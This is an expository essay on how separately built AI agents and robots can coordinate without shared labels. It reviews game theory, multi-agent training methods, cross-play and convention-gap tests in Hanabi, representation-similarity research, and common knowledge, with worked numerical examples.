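Agents that can't rely on names or wording may have no basis for choosing between options. If three levers look the same and give the same reward, two strangers who need to pull the same one can only guess. But if they play more than once and see each other's moves, the levers are no longer alike, because at least one has been pulled.

### How the past becomes a label

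Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out how players with the same goal can best settle on an option as they interact. The players must treat options alike until something distinguishes them, and players in the same position must use the same strategy. Within those limits, Crawford and Haller look for the strategy with the highest expected total payoff.

In the two-round game with three levers, a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns nothing. The players can only guess in the first round, so they match with probability 1/3. If they match, both should pull that lever again, since the other two levers are still indistinguishable.

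If the players pull different levers, each can then tell all three apart: the one they pulled, the one their partner pulled and the one neither pulled. Both players will reason in the same way, so a rule should be judged by what happens when both follow it.

| Rule after a miss | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Pull your own lever again | 0 |
| Pull your partner's lever | 0, because the players swap |
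| Toss a coin between those two | 1/2 |
| Pull the lever neither pulled | 1 |

Unlike "my lever", "the lever neither of us pulled" means the same lever to both players, so they always match in the second round. Their expected total is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Guessing in both rounds would earn 2/3 on average, and players with shared names for the levers would earn 2. The expected shortfall from not having shared names stays at 2/3 in a longer game, so over ten rounds they average 9⅓ out of 10.

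Off-belief learning doesn't find this strategy. As Muglich and colleagues point out, its agents assume that earlier moves were random, so they keep choosing at random and earn only 2/3.

Players sometimes do better by accepting a lower chance of matching now to get a clearer distinction between options later. Haller and Crawford analyse examples in which players make a move that is worse than another whatever their partner does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. A game with five levers gives a milder example. After a first miss, the players match with probability 1/2 if they choose between the two used levers, and 1/3 if they choose among the three untouched ones. The used levers are better with one round left, but the untouched levers are better with two, because a second miss leaves exactly one lever that neither player has pulled. The expected number of matches over those two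 rounds is 4/3 with the untouched levers and 5/4 with the used ones.

### What the players must already share

Three levers are an unusually easy case because there is only one best strategy. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, note that the best strategy is not unique with two levers, four levers, or six or more, and that with five it depends on how much the players discount later rounds. With two, players still have no way to settle whether to repeat a successful lever or switch. With four, a first miss leaves two used levers and two unused ones. The players then have an even chance of matching if they both choose from the same pair, whichever it is, and no chance if they choose from different pairs.

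Players also have to agree on what counts as the same lever. Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's in which one player's word for an option switches to a different option after a certain date. The same problem can arise in an ordinary warehouse. Suppose two robots both pick the red box on the left, and then somebody swaps it with the box on the right. If both robots repeat the choice that worked, one that identifies boxes by colour will now go right, while one that identifies them by position will go left.

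More generally, any finite record fits many patterns. Two matches on lever 1 are consistent with "always lever 1", but also with "lever 1 twice, then lever 2". Observation helps only if the agent initially considers its partner's actual pattern possible.

Goyal and Janssen give an example in which two players never match. One player assigns a probability of 1/2 to the partner always pulling lever 1, 1/3 to the partner pulling lever 2 once and then lever 1 for good, 1/9 to the partner switching after two rounds, 1/27 after three, and so on. The partner actually pulls lever 2 every time. After every round, the player still puts the chance of lever 1 coming next at 2/3, and so keeps pulling lever 1. If the player had moved just one percentage point of belief from "always lever 1" to "always lever 2" at the start, four rounds would have been enough to correct the mistake.

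Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions have to exist before others can emerge. This seems right, but the starting convention can be modest. "Repeat what worked" applies to many tasks, unlike an agreement on the names of levers, which applies to only one.

People don't always find the best strategy, even when there is only one. Blume and Gneezy (2000), in *An experimental investigation of optimal learning in coordination games*, found that people sometimes learned optimally when the task was simple and they had little information. Irrelevant information and complexity both hindered optimal learning.

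In a later experiment, *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) asked pairs to pick the same sector of a disc with two black sectors and three white ones. The disc was rotated and flipped at random for each player. In one version, exactly one white sector lay between the two black ones, so players who noticed this could match every time. Those who noticed only the colours could match at most half the time, by picking a black sector. Some people failed to match even when they were paired with themselves.

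Before playing, some players could choose to take an outside payment instead. The payment was worth at least as much as picking a black sector, so declining it made sense only for someone who had spotted the distinct sector and hoped the partner had too. The results gave some support to the idea that players decline the payment as a signal and that partners respond to it.

### Watching where the partner looks

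Strangers who have to pick the same card can also follow each other's eyes. Benintendi and colleagues built a version of this for AI agents on top of other-play, with its scrambled labels. It works as follows:

1. Each agent's network produces an attention map, a grid of weights showing which parts of the image it is focusing on.
2. The program translates the partner's previous map into the agent's own frame, by undoing the partner's relabelling and applying the agent's. It adds the result to the agent's next image.
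3. During training, a detector picks out the objects that matter for the task, and the program adds up each agent's attention on each object.
4. Training pushes each agent's attention towards the objects its partner is looking at now or will look at soon. In the card game, an object the partner will reach in k steps has weight 0.9^k.

For example, if the partner is looking at one card now and will look at another in two steps, the weights are 1 and 0.81. The agent's target is then about 55% attention on the first card and 45% on the second.

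In the card game, two agents see the same five cards, with the colours and positions scrambled separately for each agent during training. They spend seven rounds pointing at cards and then each choose one in private, scoring 1 if they choose the same card and 0 otherwise. In the second task, two agents on a 12 × 12 grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they must lift each apple together. The third task is the *OvercookedV2* kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe.

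| Task | Ordinary training, self-play | Ordinary training, cross-play | Joint attention, self-play | Joint attention, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Apples | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

The card result is the clearest. Other-play and high entropy training scored only 0.2, which is chance. Removing any one of the three ingredients (scrambled labels, sight of the partner's attention, or the focus on relevant objects) also reduced cross-play to chance. An older method that rewarded agents for similar attention maps produced perfect self-play but chance-level cross-play, because agents that train together can align their attention on anything, including a meaningless spot that only they have learned to use.

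The kitchen result is weaker. Joint attention's lead could be luck, since other-play averaged 116.8 and high entropy training 125.3, with standard errors of 10.9 and 14.4. The cooks also had little chance to use joint attention, because their fields of view overlapped for only 262 of 400 steps. During those steps, the shared area averaged 11 of the 50 cells each cook could see.

It is also unclear how much of the success in the card game is due to attention. The agents' inputs do not include their partner's pointing, so attention is the only signal between them. If they could see each other point, the approach from the lever games would be enough. They would point at random, move to untouched cards after each miss, and agree by the third round at the latest. Attention should be more useful in tasks like the one with the apples, where agents have no free moves to use for pointing.

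The method assumes that the builder can list the task's symmetries and has a detector for relevant objects during training. It also assumes that each agent can see its partner's attention. Unlike a person's gaze, a neural network's attention map isn't visible to others, so two firms would have to agree to transmit these maps in a format and frame of reference that both systems can read. Benintendi and colleagues did not have to solve this problem because they tested only agents from the same program with different random seeds. They also leave open whether people could use the signal.

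### When there is enough time, and when there is not

Settling on an option during the interaction takes time, so a safe option can be better when the interaction is short. Suppose the three-lever game has a fourth lever that looks different and pays 0.9 for a match. Over n rounds, pulling it every time earns 0.9n, while searching among the other three earns n − 2/3 on average. Searching is therefore better only if the game lasts at least seven rounds.

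That assumes a miss carries no penalty. If each miss carries a penalty of c, searching is worthwhile only when n is greater than 6⅔ × (1 + c). With a penalty of 1,000, that means more than 6,600 rounds with the same partner. Two systems that meet only once, or that could do serious damage on the first attempt, need to settle on an option beforehand.

Similar reasoning applies when partners have to act differently. Treutlein and colleagues mention a 1999 method by Boutilier in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they succeed. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow crossing and each goes with probability p at every attempt. If p is ½, they need two attempts on average, but both go at the same time about once for every two successful crossings. Lowering p to 1/10 reduces this to about once in 18 successful crossings, but raises the average number of attempts to between five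 and six.

The better solution is to make mistakes easy to recover from. A car that chooses to go can begin by edging forward a little. If both cars do this at once, they can stop and try again, and if only one does, the other can wait. This works only if each car can detect the other's small movement and treats it as a claim to go first. Their random choices must also be independent, because identical cars that start from the same random seed will keep making the same move.

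### When cautious agents never settle

Training or instructing agents to avoid arbitrary conventions can also stop them from forming useful ones. Hayler and colleagues tested this by having language models play the ten-round signalling games with copies of themselves. Revealing the lever every round earns a safe total of 50, while a working code earns 10 a round. In the harder version, the link between buttons and signals is hidden, so the players can't take a code from the wording. But the link stays fixed for all ten rounds, so they can form a code as they play. The table shows average scores with and without an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions.

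| Game and model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Standard, GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Hidden link, Grok 4.1 Fast | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Hidden link, GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 49.9 |

The instruction prevented some bad games. Without it, GPT-5.2 fell below the safe total in 16% of standard games. But the instruction also made the agents reveal the lever round after round when one experiment that sacrificed few points could have given them a code. In the harder version, programs written by Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.5 when paired with each other, which is what a pair earns if Bob quits once for 0.5 and then guesses correctly nine times.

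Compared with revealing, such an experiment gives up 4.5 in the first round and gains 5 in every later round, so it yields a higher total even in a two-round game if both players draw the same lesson from it. But the players may draw different lessons. Gemini's programs averaged only 65.4 with programs by other models.

Caution can also produce a standstill. In a game where a bridge collapses if both players stay on it, the same instruction raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score from about −150 to −16, a score possible only if the bridge never collapsed. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, because each player kept waiting for the other to step on.

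Off-belief learning, which also ignores conventions that form during play, has the same weakness. Adding levels doesn't fix it, because the agent at each level interprets a move as the choice of an agent one level down and so never learns the habits of its particular partner.

Hayler and colleagues prefer too little coordination to too much, because falsely assuming that a code is shared can be catastrophic. They regard avoiding both as an open problem. Their preference makes sense for a single meeting or a dangerous task. In a long task where mistakes can be corrected, it would be better to start with the safe option if there is one, test a possible code when a mistake would do little harm, and keep using the code only while it works.

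## How partners fail when they ignore different things, and how to test for it

When an agent scores low with an unfamiliar partner, the remedy depends on which input differences each agent was ignoring. A small game separates the possibilities. Two agents see the same card, which is equally likely to show a red circle, a blue circle, a red square or a blue square. Without talking, each agent goes left or right, and they score 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they don't.

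Four builders could train four different agents:

- the shape agent goes left for a circle and right for a square;
- the colour agent goes left for red and right for blue;
- the reversed colour agent goes left for blue and right for red;
- the constant agent always goes left.

| | Shape | Colour | Reversed colour | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
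| Reversed colour | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every agent scores 1 with its own copy, so the failures only appear when different agents are paired. The shape agent and the colour agent both go left for a red circle and right for a blue square. They go different ways for a red square or a blue circle, so they average 0.5. The two colour agents respond to colour in opposite ways, so they always fail together. The constant agent ignores a difference that each of the others acts on, and matches them half the time by luck.

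Opposite meanings are the easiest mismatch to fix, because reversing one agent's choices raises the score from 0 to 1. When the shape agent is paired with the colour agent, reversing the shape agent's choices would leave the score at 0.5, so one of them has to switch to the other's feature. When one agent ignores the card, either that agent has to start using it or its partner has to stop.

All three mismatches occur outside this game. Hayler and colleagues recorded Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 giving the same light opposite meanings in the cat-and-dog game. Two warehouse robots act on different features if one identifies a box by its colour and the other by its position. In a case from Hanabi, one agent reads a signal that its partner never meant to send, and detecting this requires a finer test than the score.

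A mismatch can also stay hidden if the features usually go together. If 95% of circles are red and 95% of squares are blue, the shape agent and the colour agent score 0.95 together. The builders might attribute the remaining failures to noise until the agents fail on a batch of blue circles. Test inputs should therefore vary the features independently, even if the features are correlated in real inputs.

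### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table like the one above is a natural first test because it only requires running the agents together. A cross-play score far below what each agent earns with a copy of itself shows that the two don't work together, but rarely shows why. In the card game, a score of 0.5 could mean that the agents use different features or that one of them ignores the card.

Averaging the cells loses even more information. If a large population is half colour agents and half reversed colour agents, the average cross-play score is 0.5, although no pair scores 0.5. Builders should look at each cell separately, and at both seatings when the players have different roles.

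Cross-play tests also need enough training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* used eight runs for each version of its program, partly because cross-play scores tend to form clusters that a few runs could miss. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. If all eight play one another, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, which could make a sound method look bad. The study also discarded 11 of its 22 versions because their self-play scores were too low. This is sensible for testing whether competent agents are compatible, but the good result applies only to versions that had already learned to play.

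*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) paired Hanabi agents from different levels of off-belief learning. Only agents above level 1 read intentions into a partner's hints. Pairs from levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points. Level 1 paired with level 5 averaged only 18.6, although the level-1 agent scored 21.1 with a copy of itself and the level-5 agent scored about 24.1 with its own copy. The scores alone don't show which hints caused the drop.

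### Changing the input on purpose

A tester can find out what an agent acts on by changing one feature while keeping the rest fixed. If only the shape changes, only the shape agent changes direction. If only the colour changes, both colour agents change direction, and the direction each takes shows how it responds to that colour. The tester has to repeat this starting from every card, because another agent might respond to combinations of features, such as going left for red circles and blue squares.

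Many tasks also have changes that clearly should affect the decision, such as a wide crate on an oncoming robot, and changes that clearly shouldn't, such as new paint on that robot. Testing only the paint isn't enough, because a robot that always swerves right passes every paint test, and so does one with a broken camera.

Research on image recognition shows how easily testers can overlook this. Much of it dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system err. The usual worry was that networks were too sensitive to changes that people barely notice. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that they also ignore too much. In the experiments, the researchers could change the content that determines the class of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity.

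In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that making a network less sensitive to changes that don't matter can make it ignore more changes that do. A common defence is to train the network to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. But changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a network trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies it as a 3.

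One of the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label for 87% of test images, however the images were altered, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered images within that limit and asked people to label them. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is about chance for ten digits. The guarantee still held, because it covered only whether the network's label stayed the same, and for many of these images the correct label had changed.

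A better threshold wouldn't solve this, because the distance itself is wrong. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 4, while drawing the same 3 with a thicker pen is a change of size 6. The distance then puts the 5 closer to the original than the thick 3 is. A network that ignores every change up to size 5 misreads the 5, and one that ignores only changes up to size 3 may still misread the thick 3.

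Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a correct measure of distance between inputs is as hard as solving the task. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, a program could label any image by comparing it with one example of each digit. So a tester generally needs a separate way to judge which changes matter, such as the rules of a game or the opinions of a group of people.

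Renaming the options or translating the prompt tests only whether a language model is too sensitive. The tester should also change a payoff and check that the model's choice changes when it should.

These tests find only differences that somebody thought to vary. They are also awkward to use when the signal is a partner's choice of action. In Hanabi, for example, editing a hint would change the facts it states as well as any code it carries.

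### The convention gap in Hanabi

Hanabi gives a more direct measure of what players read into each other's choices. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate how often the cards that players choose to play would be expected to fail, given only the facts in the hints and the cards in view, and subtract how often those cards actually fail. The difference, in percentage points, is the convention gap.

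In their worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Excluding the copies the player can see leaves eight possible cards: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of these would fit, so playing the card has a 5/8 chance of failing, or 62.5%. This assumes that no hint restricts the rest of the hand. If players in this position failed only 20% of the time, the gap between the expected and actual failure rates would be 42.5 percentage points.

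The measure rests on a proof. Suppose the shuffle is fair, the player knows only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the facts they reveal. Then every deck order that fits those facts remains equally likely, and the gap approaches zero over many games. If the gap persists in fair games between players with no outside information, the partner's choices must have carried information about the hidden cards beyond those facts.

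A positive gap doesn't necessarily indicate a shared convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. A gap of zero is even harder to interpret, because positive and negative gaps can cancel, and a player who plays only cards it is certain are playable has a gap of zero with any partner.

People playing with people had a gap of 26.2 points across 425 games. The games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably have a smaller gap. Across the five levels of off-belief learning, the gap rose steadily from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Judging by the facts alone, 7.8% of the level-1 agent's plays should have failed, and about 6.2% did. For the level-5 agent, 24.1% should have failed, but only about 2.4% did.

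A larger gap doesn't mean better play. The level-5 agent averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52.

The gap is more useful when the tester calculates it for each situation. Fukushima and Puphal found that three-quarters of the level-5 agent's gap comes from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. Based on the facts, these plays have a 41.1% chance of failing, but they fail only 0.8% of the time when the agent plays with a copy of itself, because both have learned that a colour hint means "play this card".

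The level-5 agent failed 13.3% of the time after a colour hint from a level-1 partner. It kept interpreting colour hints as coded instructions, but its partner wasn't using that code. The level-1 agent failed on at most 1.4% of its own plays after a colour hint. This mismatch explains the low score in the cross-play table. To fix it, the level-5 agent should trust colour hints less when its partner hasn't shown that it uses the code.

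People make the same mistake with some AI partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three AI agents. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and the third, called Outer, did not. Judged by the facts alone, the cards people played should have failed 38% to 41% of the time with all three agents. They actually failed 14.4% of the time with the most compatible partner and 34.4% of the time with Outer. Two enthusiasts made more than half of the human plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared in comparisons of the same people's games with different agents.

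The situations also show which conventions an agent lacks. After a colour hint about one card, experienced people sometimes play a different card that has received no hint. Based only on what is known about the card, this play should fail 69.6% of the time, but it failed only 5.7% of the time in the human games. The level-5 agent rarely makes such a play, so it would probably not respond to a person who used this signal.

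### Removing conventions

A gap shows where players depart from the literal facts, but not how much they depend on a convention. To measure that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal barred pairs of level-5 agents from playing cards in certain situations. An agent about to do so had to take its next-best action instead.

They chose the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. Blocking each one separately lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, but blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Even the separate losses came mostly from ordinary disruption. Blocking the top situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, and blocking the same number of plays at random lowered it by 0.27.

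The agents could often convey the same meaning in another way. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked every immediate play after a colour hint, the agents waited and played many of the cards a turn later, and the score fell by about 2 points. When the researchers banned playing any card for which hints had revealed only the colour, waiting no longer helped, and the score fell by almost 6 points.

Agents may rely on a suspicious signal even if removing it changes little, because they may have several substitutes for it. To test this, a builder has to block the signal and its substitutes together. But the resulting drop in performance may overstate how much the agents need these conventions, because they had no chance to retrain and find a better way to play without them.

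The convention gap requires a task where someone can calculate the exact odds of failure from the known facts, which is possible with a deck of 50 cards but not with traffic.

### Inputs that one network can't tell apart

Another approach starts with a network's blind spots and so needs no list of differences. It works as follows:

1. Show the first network a real image and record its internal activity at a chosen stage.
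2. Start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the noise produces almost the same activity.
3. Show both images to the second network.
4. Measure whether they look the same to it as well.

The first network now treats two very different images as the same. If the second network doesn't, the two ignore different things.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues developed this test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), partly with cars run by different learning systems in mind. They trained pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights to sort small photographs into ten classes. Some pairs had adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input. In the table, ordinary similarity compares how two networks arrange the same real images. Shared invariance has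 two values because either network can supply the images. All scores are at most 1.

| Training | Ordinary similarity | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.09 and 0.06 |
| Both adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 0.10 and 0.08 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 and 0.51 | 0.05 and 0.07 |

Two networks with standard training look almost identical by the usual measure of similarity, but they ignore only some of the same differences. On images built from changes that one network ignores, the two gave the same label only 35% to 52% of the time. Tests on real images can't reveal this, because those images don't contain the strange changes that only one network ignores.

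The test is asymmetric because one network may ignore everything the other ignores and more. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input ignores all input differences, including those its partner responds to.

To test the worst case, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one network can't tell apart but the other represents as differently as possible. Every pair of networks scored 0.10 or less, so even the adversarially trained networks don't ignore all the same differences. The ordinary test is therefore better for comparing pairs, but someone who deliberately looks for a mismatch may still find one in a pair that scores high.

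Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that two systems will ignore the same things either. Nanda and colleagues also compared three training methods meant to make networks robust to the same kind of small change. For most pairs of methods, the networks shared only about half of their invariances, far less than two networks trained by the same method. Firms that want their systems to ignore the same things would do better to agree on a training method than on a robustness target.

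In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise model metamers, which are images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound. When people sorted metamers from ten standard vision networks into 16 categories, they did well on those from early stages of processing but were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which look like noise. People also failed to recognise words in late-stage metamers from two speech networks.

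Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, and the metamers that were hard for them were mostly also hard for people. If all networks ignored the same differences that people notice, they would have recognised each other's metamers, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, but not as easy as natural images.

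A system can pass this test by ignoring nothing. For example, if a program just copies its input, the only image it can't distinguish from a picture of a cat is that same picture, which everyone recognises. The paint test has the opposite weakness, because a system can pass it by ignoring everything, so it makes sense to use both tests.

In newer work, the result also depended on how the tester found the images. With the search method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious (2025)*, late-stage images from standard networks were much easier to recognise than metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers (2025)* optimised each image for several networks at once, which produced natural-looking, recognisable images even for late stages. Builders could use this method to look for differences that all their systems ignore, but they would need access to the internals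 of every network.

### Are separately trained models converging?

This testing might become less necessary if capable models all represented the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text.

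The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. More capable language models had more matches.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Larger networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how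 far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still show convergence also differ from those that don't in what they compare, not only in whether they measure neighbours or overall structure.

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds one of the same make. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the large collections. This is more encouraging for two robots that both use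 cameras, though they would still disagree about many of the closest matches.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think much of the dispute arises because some studies use stricter tests than others. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 but a far smaller share of 15 million, so at least part of the fall in overlap reflects a harder test. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the overlap stays roughly stable. They also show that correcting for the choice of the best layer can itself remove a trend. When language models were compared at a fixed layer, the trend towards greater overall similarity survived, so the researchers consider global convergence still an open question.

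Some of the similarity may come from the models' shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* found that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models also reasoned differently despite having similar representations. Most of this research concerns still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* notes that little research has examined models that predict the effects of actions, as a robot must.

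The debate matters less for coordination than it first appears. Koepke and colleagues cite work showing that models can behave alike even when their representations differ. Models can also share a representation but act on it differently, like the two cars with identical similarity metrics and opposite traffic-light conventions.

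## What independently built agents can know in common

Agents that notice the same things can still fail to coordinate if neither can count on the other having noticed them. In the lever game, the odd lever is worth pulling only if the partner has also seen that it is odd, expects the first player to have seen it, and so on. Separately built agents rarely have this kind of common knowledge about anything useful, and how much they lose without it depends on the task.

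### More than everyone knowing

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people follow a convention only if it is common knowledge that they all prefer to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses an old puzzle to show how common knowledge differs from everyone simply knowing something.

Two of the diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each diner sees every face except their own, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. At the second, both messy diners reach for a napkin, because each has realised that if the other were the only messy one, that person would have seen only clean faces and moved at the first ring.

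The cook told the diners something they all already knew. But before the announcement, each messy diner thought the other might see only clean faces, and so might not know that anyone was messy. The announcement removed that doubt and every further doubt of the same kind.

Nobody can think through infinitely many steps of "she knows that he knows", so Lewis looked for a few conditions that imply them all. There must be a public fact, such as the announcement, that everyone has reason to believe and that gives everyone reason to believe the others do too. This fact must also support the conclusion in question. People must also know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, so that each can tell what the others will conclude. Separately built systems often fail to meet this last condition, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did in the cat-and-dog game.

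### Differences that both agents can rely on

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge in a way that a program can check, starting from the situations that each agent can't tell apart.

In one example, two robots each weigh a load and then have to choose the same route, the lift or the ramp. Their scales always show 10 or 20 kg for a light load and 80 or 90 kg for a heavy one, but the two readings may differ by 10 kg. The table gives the probability of each pair of readings.

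| | B reads 10 | B reads 20 | B reads 80 | B reads 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads 20 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A reads 80 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| A reads 90 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A builder can find out which differences the robots can safely use as follows:

1. Draw a point for each reading of each robot.
2. Draw a line between a reading of A and a reading of B if the two can occur together.
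3. Find the connected pieces, meaning the sets of points that one can travel between along the lines.
4. Let the robots' choices depend only on which piece their readings are in.

The readings here form two pieces, one with all the light ones and one with all the heavy ones. If A took the lift at 10 kg and the ramp at 20 kg, then B, reading 10 kg, could not know which route A was about to take, so any choice B made would sometimes fail to match A's. To match every time, A and B must both treat 10 kg and 20 kg alike.

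In Aumann's terms, it is common knowledge that the load is light. Robot A knows that B has a light reading, knows that B knows the same about A, and never reaches the possibility of a heavy reading, however far it continues this chain of reasoning. The robots still need a convention for which loads take the lift.

The procedure requires a builder to know which readings the partner might have. Aumann assumes that this is common knowledge and considers the assumption harmless, because a full description of a situation includes how each person gets their information. For separate builders, this means the table must also include the partner's possible designs. If A can't rule out a partner whose broken scale always shows 10 kg, that reading can occur with any of A's readings, and the two pieces join up. So the more kinds of partner a robot has to allow for, the fewer differences it can use with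 certainty.

According to *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015), at least four early works arrived at this structure independently. They include Aumann's, a short note by Claude Shannon (the founder of information theory), and a 1973 paper by Péter Gács and János Körner.

### One rare error

Gács and Körner measured in bits how much two sources have in common. With two equally likely pieces, the robots share one bit, enough to choose between two routes.

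*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information* (Banerjee, 2015) describes what happens when the empty cells of such a table have a small probability instead. Suppose that one time in a million, one robot gets a light reading and the other a heavy one, and that any such pair is possible. Every reading of A can now occur with every reading of B, so the table has only one piece. The shared information drops from one bit to zero, however rare the error is. The only rule that never fails is to take the same route whatever the load.

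Gács and Körner, and later Hans Witsenhausen in 1975, showed that collecting more readings doesn't restore the lost bit. Suppose each robot receives one random bit a day, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two robots' bits differ on one day in 100. If the robots act on today's bit, they fail 1% of the time. If they wait three days and act on the majority, they fail about 1.5% of the time, because a single difference can change a close majority. Witsenhausen's result implies that no rule that chooses each action half the time can fail less than 1% of the time, even with years of bits.

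This applies when each reading is of something new. If the robots weigh the same load many times, their errors average out and their totals move closer together, but the chance of a mismatch never reaches zero.

The loss is also less serious than the drop to zero suggests. Robots that send light loads to the lift and heavy ones to the ramp still succeed 999,999 times in a million. A builder needs certainty only if a single failure would be intolerable, and can otherwise judge the design by how often the agents will disagree.

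### Readings that almost agree

Light and heavy loads have a wide gap between them, but many quantities vary continuously. Two robots carry a table towards a pillar and have to pass it on the same side. Each measures the pillar's position with its own camera. If the pillar is left of the middle, they should go right, and otherwise they should go left.

Assume that the measurements follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with a correlation of 0.99, which is very high, and that each robot divides its own readings at the mean. The two readings then fall on opposite sides with probability

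arccos(0.99)/π ≈ 4.5%

or about one time in 22. The formula comes from geometry. If we plot each pair of readings as a point and rescale the axes to make the cloud of points round, the two dividing lines cross at its centre at an angle of arccos(0.99), or about 8.1 degrees. The robots disagree when the point lands in either of the two narrow wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up 16.2 of the 360 degrees.

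Better sensors that raise the correlation to 0.999 would make the unshared part of the readings ten times smaller, but would only reduce the robots' rate of disagreement from 4.5% to 1.4%. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, note that two such sources never yield a single bit that is certain to be identical unless the correlation is perfect. They also present a theorem by Christer Borell which implies that no other way of dividing the readings in half would lower the original 4.5%.

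Dividing the readings unevenly reduces disagreement between the robots. If they change their behaviour only when the pillar is more than two standard deviations to the right, they disagree about 0.6% of the time, because few readings fall near that point. So a builder should put the boundary where readings are rare, if the task allows.

### Stopping when it is close

Nearly all the disagreements occur when both readings are close to the boundary. In those cases, a robot can't tell which side its partner's reading is on, but it can tell that its own reading is close and choose a safe action, such as stopping. The table compares robots that never stop with robots that each stop when their own reading is within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean.

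| | Never stop | Stop when close |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass on the same side | 95.5% | 79.7% |
| At least one stops | 0% | 20.3% |
| They pull towards opposite sides | 4.5% | 0.008% |

Pulling towards opposite sides becomes more than 500 times rarer, because the readings now have to differ by at least 0.4 standard deviations, almost three times the typical difference. However, the agents now stop in about a fifth of cases. If a successful pass is worth 1 and a stop 0, stopping is worthwhile when dropping the table is worth less than about −3.5.

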